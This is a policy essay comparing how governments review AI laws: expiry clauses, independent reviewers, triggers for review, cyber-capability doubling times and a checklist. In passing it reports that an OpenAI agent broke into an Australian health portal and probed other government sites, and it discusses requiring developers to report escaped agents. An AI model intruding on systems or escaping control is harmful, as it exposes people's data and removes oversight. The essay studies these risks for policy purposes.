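An expiry date is supposed to solve the problem of reviews that nobody acts on. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the American law professor Jacob Gersen argued that a temporary law lets a legislature act early on poor information and decide again once it knows more. He thought this particularly useful for newly recognised risks, when lawmakers may overreact or do too little. An expiry date also shifts the burden of assembling a majority from opponents who want to repeal the law to supporters who want to keep it.

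The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás made a related case in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), which covers experimental clauses as well as sunset clauses. An experimental clause lets a government try a rule on a limited group or in a limited area for a fixed time, then evaluate it before deciding whether to extend it to everyone. For example, a government could require a few AI developers to report every escaped agent for two years and see whether the reports were useful. Ranchordás expected such clauses to help where technology changes quickly and lawmakers lack evidence. She did not think they necessarily harm legal certainty, because everyone knows the end date from the start. But an experiment treats similar people differently, so the government needs a good reason for choosing who takes part and a serious plan for evaluating the results.

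Both arguments depend on the legislature using the second decision to learn something. It may instead just extend the expiry date, as Congress has repeatedly done with its 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to demand changes. This favours well-organised companies, because the people a law protects often can't take part every time.

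Expiry dates work especially badly when many laws share one. In September 2022 the British government introduced a bill to end almost all the laws inherited from EU membership by December 2023, unless ministers chose to keep them. It first counted about 2,400 such laws, but later found closer to 4,000. Officials could not have properly reviewed that many in 15 months, and businesses did not know which rules would survive. In May 2023 the government replaced the general expiry with a list of about 600 laws to revoke. According to Gibson and Kenche, almost all of these were defunct or duplicated by other laws.

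The American health department tried a similar approach in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. Its new rule would have made regulations expire if officials failed to complete their section 610 reviews on time. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that the department later objected that the reviews would take too much money and staff time. The department withdrew the rule under President Biden in 2022, before it had taken effect. The threat of expiry would have made officials take section 610 more seriously, but patients and hospitals would have borne the risk if officials had still fallen behind.

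A gentler version of the expiry clause gives officials time to act between the review and the expiry. From 2010, Britain's coalition government combined a review within about five years with expiry after no more than seven. A department that wanted to keep a regulation had to review it first and then had up to two years to act on the findings. The government later stopped requiring expiry dates for new regulations, though departments may still use them.

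### The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation

British terrorism law combined expiry dates with an outside reviewer. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The powers would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them. It did so repeatedly, and successive versions of the act lasted until permanent legislation replaced them in 2001. From the mid-1980s an independent person reported each year on how the authorities had used the powers, so members of Parliament at least had some evidence when they voted on renewal.

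That role is now called the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The Terrorism Act 2006 requires the Home Secretary to appoint a reviewer, usually a senior barrister who serves part-time for about three years. The reviewer must report on the main terrorism statute at least once a year. The Home Secretary must put the report before Parliament, but may delay publication if it might prejudice a criminal trial.

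The reviewer has security clearance and sees secret documents that members of Parliament and journalists can't. The reviewer also talks to police and intelligence officers, defence lawyers, and people affected by the laws, then publishes a report explaining how the powers work in practice without revealing the secrets. Someone in a similar position could have read the full report of Australia's rapid review and published its legal analysis.

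By convention, the government replies publicly, saying which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. The 2006 act doesn't require it to reply or to follow any recommendation. Access to secret material also relies heavily on co-operation. The Home Secretary can weaken the system just by being slow to fill the post, which was vacant for more than six months after Max Hill left in 2018.

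The best-known success came from a review that had a deadline. In July 2014 Parliament rushed through an emergency law that made telecoms companies keep records of their customers' communications. The law was due to expire at the end of 2016, and it required the reviewer, David Anderson, to examine the government's surveillance powers in the meantime. His report of June 2015, *A Question of Trust*, made 124 recommendations, including that one comprehensible law should replace a patchwork of old powers and that judges instead of ministers should authorise the interception of communications.

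Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in November 2016, a month before the emergency law expired. The act brought most of the powers together, as Anderson had advised. The government compromised on warrants, so ministers still issue them but a judge must approve them. Anderson's report was only partly responsible for the act, because Edward Snowden's leaks and several court cases had already put pressure on ministers. But the expiry date meant that ministers could not ignore the report, and the report gave Parliament a better option than extending the emergency law.

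Other recommendations took longer. Police can question travellers at ports and airports without suspecting them of anything, and refusing to answer is a crime. In 2014 Anderson recommended a law to stop prosecutors using those answers against the traveller at trial. The government made this change in 2019, with some exceptions, after the Supreme Court had also considered the problem.

The government rejected some of Anderson's advice. The legal definition of terrorism includes certain serious acts or threats designed to "influence" a government for a political or similar cause. Anderson thought this too broad and proposed requiring an intention to coerce, compel or undermine the government. Ministers kept the original wording. He also recommended that bans on terrorist organisations should lapse after a fixed period unless the government renewed them, so that ministers would have to check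 whether each ban was still justified. Ministers rejected this too, and a banned group that wants its ban lifted still generally has to apply.

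## How the cases compare on triggers, speed and accountability

None of the nine governments appears to have appointed anyone like Britain's terrorism-law reviewer to examine its AI laws. Most have left this work to ministers and officials, who also decide how much the public sees. The United States has two rows in the table because the president controls one process and Congress controls the other.

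| Government | Who reviews | What starts the review | What it produces | Who can change the law | What the public can see | What follows if nothing is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Policy bureaux, with the Department of Justice | The Chief Executive's policy address | Proposals for laws or guidance | Legislative Council | A count of laws checked | Legislators ask questions |
| Australia | Regulators, then the Prime Minister's department | Gaps that regulators notice, then an incident | 18 recommendations | Parliament | The recommendations, not the full report | Legislators ask questions and hold hearings |
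| United Kingdom | Ministers, using AISI's tests | Ministers' choice | Letters, guidance and amendments to a bill | Parliament, and ministers by regulation if the bill passes | Test results and announcements | Legislators ask questions |
| Singapore | Ministers and the Commissioner of Cybersecurity | Ministers' choice | Guidelines and binding codes | Parliament for statutes, the commissioner for codes | Answers in parliament | Legislators ask questions |
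| EU | European Commission | Dates in the AI Act, or an expert alert | Reports, delegated acts and proposals | Parliament and Council, and the Commission for some parts | Review reports | Parliament or the Council can sue over a missed review |
| California | Department of Technology | A yearly date | Recommended definitions | State legislature | A report to legislators | A public tracker shows that the report is late |
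| US executive orders | Commerce Department and the NSA | The president's order | A list of state laws, and secret hacking tests | Congress for statutes, the president for the orders | The orders, but few results | Agencies answer to the president |
| US information-sharing law | Congress | An expiry date | A renewal, so far a short one | Congress | Bills and votes | The law lapses |
| Taiwan | Each ministry | A two-year deadline | Changed laws or guidelines | Legislature | A risk framework and a count of AI uses | Old laws continue, and the Control Yuan may investigate |
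| Japan | The Prime Minister's AI headquarters | A promise to revise the plan yearly | A new plan, and a study of legal changes | Parliament | The plan | The old plan continues |

In most of these places, a minister who does nothing faces little more than awkward questions. Inaction has the harshest consequence under the American information-sharing law, but it falls on the companies the law protects rather than the legislators who failed to renew it.

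### What each trigger misses

A scheduled review misses whatever happens after officials stop collecting evidence, which can be long before they publish. The European Commission's first yearly report covered incidents up to May 2025 and came out in May 2026. If the second takes another year, legislators will by then be relying on evidence almost two years old. The great advantage of a scheduled review is that it can begin without anyone first noticing a problem.

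A capability test can catch a dangerous model before it hurts anyone if the testers have access to the model and a hard enough test. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no intentional way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

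The results also gave no early warning. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the next model tested, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed. A law that required action once a model could solve Zero Energy would have gone from irrelevant to urgent between these two OpenAI models.

A government that put such a test into law would have to defend it in court. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a misconfigured router let the models appear to be inside the network. A developer facing expensive duties because of the result would cite the router fault. AISI can admit such faults freely, partly because no legal duty depends on its tests.

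The drawback of that freedom is that nobody has to respond to Britain's measurements of hacking ability, which are some of the best published. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, DSIT, the science department that then housed AISI, promised regular reports on AI trends but said the first was "not intended to make policy recommendations".

An incident can start a review only if somebody notices it and tells the government promptly. OpenAI blamed part of its delay in reporting the Medicare intrusion on "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

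Officials also have to decide what counts as an incident. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent's use of three other official websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But according to a later account, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website. A trigger that counts only successful break-ins would miss such attempts, which may warn a government of a risk before it causes harm.

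The amount of harm is a poor guide to which incidents will prompt a review of AI law. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists other Australian breaches, including one at the energy company Origin in late July that exposed the card and bank details of about 900,000 customers. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found no sign that its agent had read any patient's records, but the incident still raised questions about AI law because people knew that an agent was responsible. A much larger breach by an agent would not have raised those questions if nobody had realised that an agent caused it.

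A political decision can respond to something that no test or timetable anticipated, as Japan's early revision of its plan did. But it depends on ministers' attention, and they may act only once the public is angry. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warn that a backlash could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. They prefer to specify in advance which thresholds would be dangerous and what should happen when AI crosses them. They are writing about AI that automates AI research, and they are unsure whether slowing it down would do more good than harm. Agreeing on thresholds before an emergency makes just as much sense for hacking.

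The best arrangement is probably to review the law on a fixed schedule and allow a test result or incident to trigger an earlier review. Scheduled reviews would catch slow changes that nobody reports, and early reviews would catch sudden ones. EU law provides for both, but its yearly check leaves out the duties on general-purpose models, while its scientific panel's alerts concern only those models.

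### Doubling times and review intervals

How often a government should review its AI law depends partly on how fast the models are changing. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), the April letter to business leaders from Kendall and the security minister, Jarvis, gave a doubling time of four months but did not explain what was doubling.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* does explain its method, and gives a slightly longer doubling time of 4.7 months, which remains the institute's latest published estimate. AISI estimated how long a human expert would need for each of a set of self-contained hacking tasks, by timing experts on more than a third of them and asking experts to estimate the rest. It then calculated the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time using no more than 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read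 and write. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI estimated the doubling time in February 2026 from how this length had grown among the best models available at each point since late 2024.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a slower rate. It tested models with help from ten security professionals and estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

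If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. The table gives this factor for three intervals, the shortest being the 47 days Australia's rapid review took.

| Interval | Doubling every 4 months (ministers' letter) | Every 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | Every 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | Every 8 months (AISI, November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
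| 47 days | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 5.9 times | 4.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 34 times | 19 times | 8 times |

The ministers' rate implies about 0.4 doublings in 47 days, three in a year and six in two years. Starting from 16 minutes, the best models would complete tasks of just over two hours after a year and about 17 hours after two. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, so the institute would need a new test before the end of the second year.

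This calculation extends a trend in task length and does not forecast harm. AISI fitted its curve to a small number of past models and describes it as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5 months, which puts the two-year figure anywhere from 58 times down to 28. More importantly, a model that can complete a task eight times as long does not do eight times the damage. The damage depends on who can use the model, how well its targets protect themselves and how quickly they repair flaws, and defenders can use the same models.

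The estimate could also be too low. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend, and AISI did not know whether they were the start of a faster trend. The token limit also holds scores down. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit used in the doubling estimate.

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is a more practical guide to how long a government can wait. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 from February at short hacking tasks, and about as good as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November at longer simulated attacks. It was therefore four to seven months behind, whereas earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

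Suppose a government finishes its yearly review in January, and in February a company announces a model with a dangerous new ability, available only to selected customers. At that pace, a similar model could be available for anyone to download by September, four months before the next review. The government could still regulate how people use it, but could no longer prevent them from getting it.

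Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. Taiwan's deadline for changing its laws is in January 2028 and the EU's wider evaluations begin in August 2028, so both may come too late to influence who gets that ability first. Haigh also advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He meant companies' own security plans, but a legal review based on evidence from 2025 has much the same problem.

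No government could review its whole statute book every four months, but a government could do a full review each year and have a technical agency check every few months whether the rules still cover the models found to be dangerous in tests.

### From a finding to a binding rule

Governments have been much quicker to reach findings than to make rules. British ministers wrote to business leaders eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos. President Trump signed his order on testing after 56 days, and Japan adopted its new plan after 98. None of these documents placed a binding safety duty on developers. The EU and California had such duties, but under laws passed before Mythos existed.

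Britain's quick finding depended on preparation. Farrell notes that AISI can pay technical experts twice the normal civil service salary because the government counts the cost as research spending. A simplified approval process also lets it hire faster. A government that waits for a crisis before recruiting testers will probably get its findings much later.

Speed can also make findings less precise. A week after the ministers' letter, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services that AISI had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws than earlier models, although it also called this a clear escalation. Kendall and Jarvis had said "substantially more capable" about the same evaluation. The difference hardly matters in a letter of advice, but in a regulation it could decide whether a company had to comply.

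Turning a finding into a rule takes longer because somebody has to settle the rule's wording and get it approved. In September, the Australian government intended to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. By November, Computertrends was reporting that the government planned to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

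The time needed depends mostly on whether somebody already has the power to make the change:

| Route to a binding rule | Time it might take | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's commissioner amends a code | Days or weeks | Covers only owners of designated systems |
| The European Commission designates a model | Weeks, if the evidence is good | Covers one model at a time |
| The Commission adopts a delegated act | Up to three months for objections, or six if extended, plus drafting | Can change only some parts of the AI Act |
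| The EU passes an amending law | 250 days for the Digital Omnibus | Needs Parliament and the Council to agree |
| California passes an ordinary bill | About a year from the January recommendation | Legislators can ignore the recommendation |
| Hong Kong's Law Reform Commission studies an offence | Three and a half years from consultation to report on hacking | The government must still introduce a bill |

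A government that wants to respond within weeks must therefore create the power to do so in advance. Without such a power, even uncontroversial changes are slow. In February 2022, Hong Kong began a systematic review to adapt its colonial-era laws, and it finished the adaptation in November 2026, according to *Adaptation of laws completed*.

A rapid review can also reach its recommendations without publicly settling the hardest legal question. The Insider reported that Australia's taskforce was supposed to check whether OpenAI had broken the law, and that government sources already thought a breach unlikely when the work began.

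### Votes on bills and ministers' powers

Legislators can read a bill, propose amendments and put their votes on record. Companies and campaign groups can lobby them to change a clause. This makes a bill the more accountable way to change a law, at least when legislators pay attention to the change.

Legislators often can't examine every change in a large bill closely. Hong Kong's legislators held 13 committee meetings on three omnibus bills adapting colonial-era laws, which ran to more than 750 pages. That was probably enough for replacing outdated wording, but a new duty for AI developers in a similar bill might get only a few minutes of discussion. Congress has given its information-sharing law little more attention than that when extending it in bills to fund the whole government.

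With delegated legislation, legislators debate the limits of the power once and cannot improve the details afterwards. They also have less time to work out what a technical change means, and they may not want to reject a whole regulation because of one bad paragraph.

A delegated power does, though, make inaction harder to excuse. A minister who can sign a regulation without waiting for a bill can't blame a crowded parliamentary timetable, and legislators know exactly whom to question. They can hold the minister to account only if they know there is a problem, so the power should come with a duty to publish the evidence.

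The choice between delegated legislation and a bill should depend on what needs changing. Delegated legislation suits benchmarks, reporting forms and deadlines for repairing software, because these need frequent updates and the legislature has already decided who must comply. A new crime or a power to shut down data centres should require a bill, because a mistake could send someone to prison or close a business.

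Emergencies fall in between, and British law already has the "made affirmative" procedure for them. A regulation made this way takes effect soon after the minister signs it but lapses unless Parliament approves it within a set period, often 28 or 40 days. If an act had granted the power, a minister could use this procedure to restrict a dangerous model at once, and would then have to defend the decision to Parliament while people still remembered the reasons for it.

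### Delay, executive power and uncertainty for companies

A continuing review lets ministers answer questions without having decided anything. Hong Kong's legislators heard much the same answer for months, and the poor record of older review clauses suggests that such delays are normal. Ministers can reply that a law written too early may regulate the wrong thing, as one based on AISI's April test would have done.

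That justifies caution about thresholds, but not postponing duties that would be useful whatever the models can do. Fist and colleagues want early measures to impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risk turns out to be unlikely. A duty to report escaped agents meets that standard, because a developer whose agents never escape has nothing to report. Governments can also separate urgent work from a wider review. The Standard's *Govt to combat use of AI in criminal activities* (2026) reported that Hong Kong planned a separate consultation for late 2026 on getting technology and telecoms companies to detect and remove fraudulent content, including AI-generated content.

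Another objection is that continuous review shifts power from legislatures to ministers and officials. The same people may judge the evidence, write the rule and enforce it. Clause 37 of Britain's cybersecurity bill and the NSA's secret threshold are the clearest examples of this danger.

The best argument for letting ministers act is that when the legislature is slow, companies often decide instead, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they chose how widely to release their April models. Voters had no say in either choice, whereas a minister at least has to answer to a legislature. This justifies giving ministers limited powers over technical details, with a period for objections and a way to revoke the powers, as in the EU's AI Act, but it does not justify letting ministers weaken the checks on those powers.

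Companies complain that they can't plan if the rules keep changing. If officials revise a rule every year and each revision takes six months to put into practice, a company spends half its time adapting. Small companies suffer most because they have fewer lawyers. A large developer may even benefit if its smaller competitors struggle to keep up.

Schrepel proposes settling in advance how the law will change. For instance, a government could bring all routine changes into force on the same day each year, with six months' notice, and allow exceptions only for emergencies. Companies would still face some uncertainty, but they also face it without a review, as Anthropic did when the US Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June. Companies also have to change their practices because of new models, whatever the law requires. In December the NCSC advised them to repair flaws within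 hours rather than days, according to Help Net Security.

### A checklist for continuous reviews

None of the nine cases fully meets all six tests below for continuous review of AI laws. The EU probably comes closest, but neither Parliament nor the Council has to respond to the Commission's yearly report.

1. Who is responsible for finishing the review? There should be a named minister, official or public body, even if many departments do the work.
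2. When will it happen again? The law should set an interval. A single pass through the statute book does not count, however thorough it is.
3. What can start it early? A specified test result, incident or expert alert should oblige someone to look again before the next date.
4. What must the reviewers publish? They should publish their findings and reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. The number of laws they have checked is not a finding.
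5. Who has to respond, and by when? A minister should have to accept or reject each recommendation publicly by a fixed date. A promise to "consider" it is not enough.
6. How can an accepted recommendation become binding? Someone should already have the power to make the change, or the government should set a date for introducing a bill.
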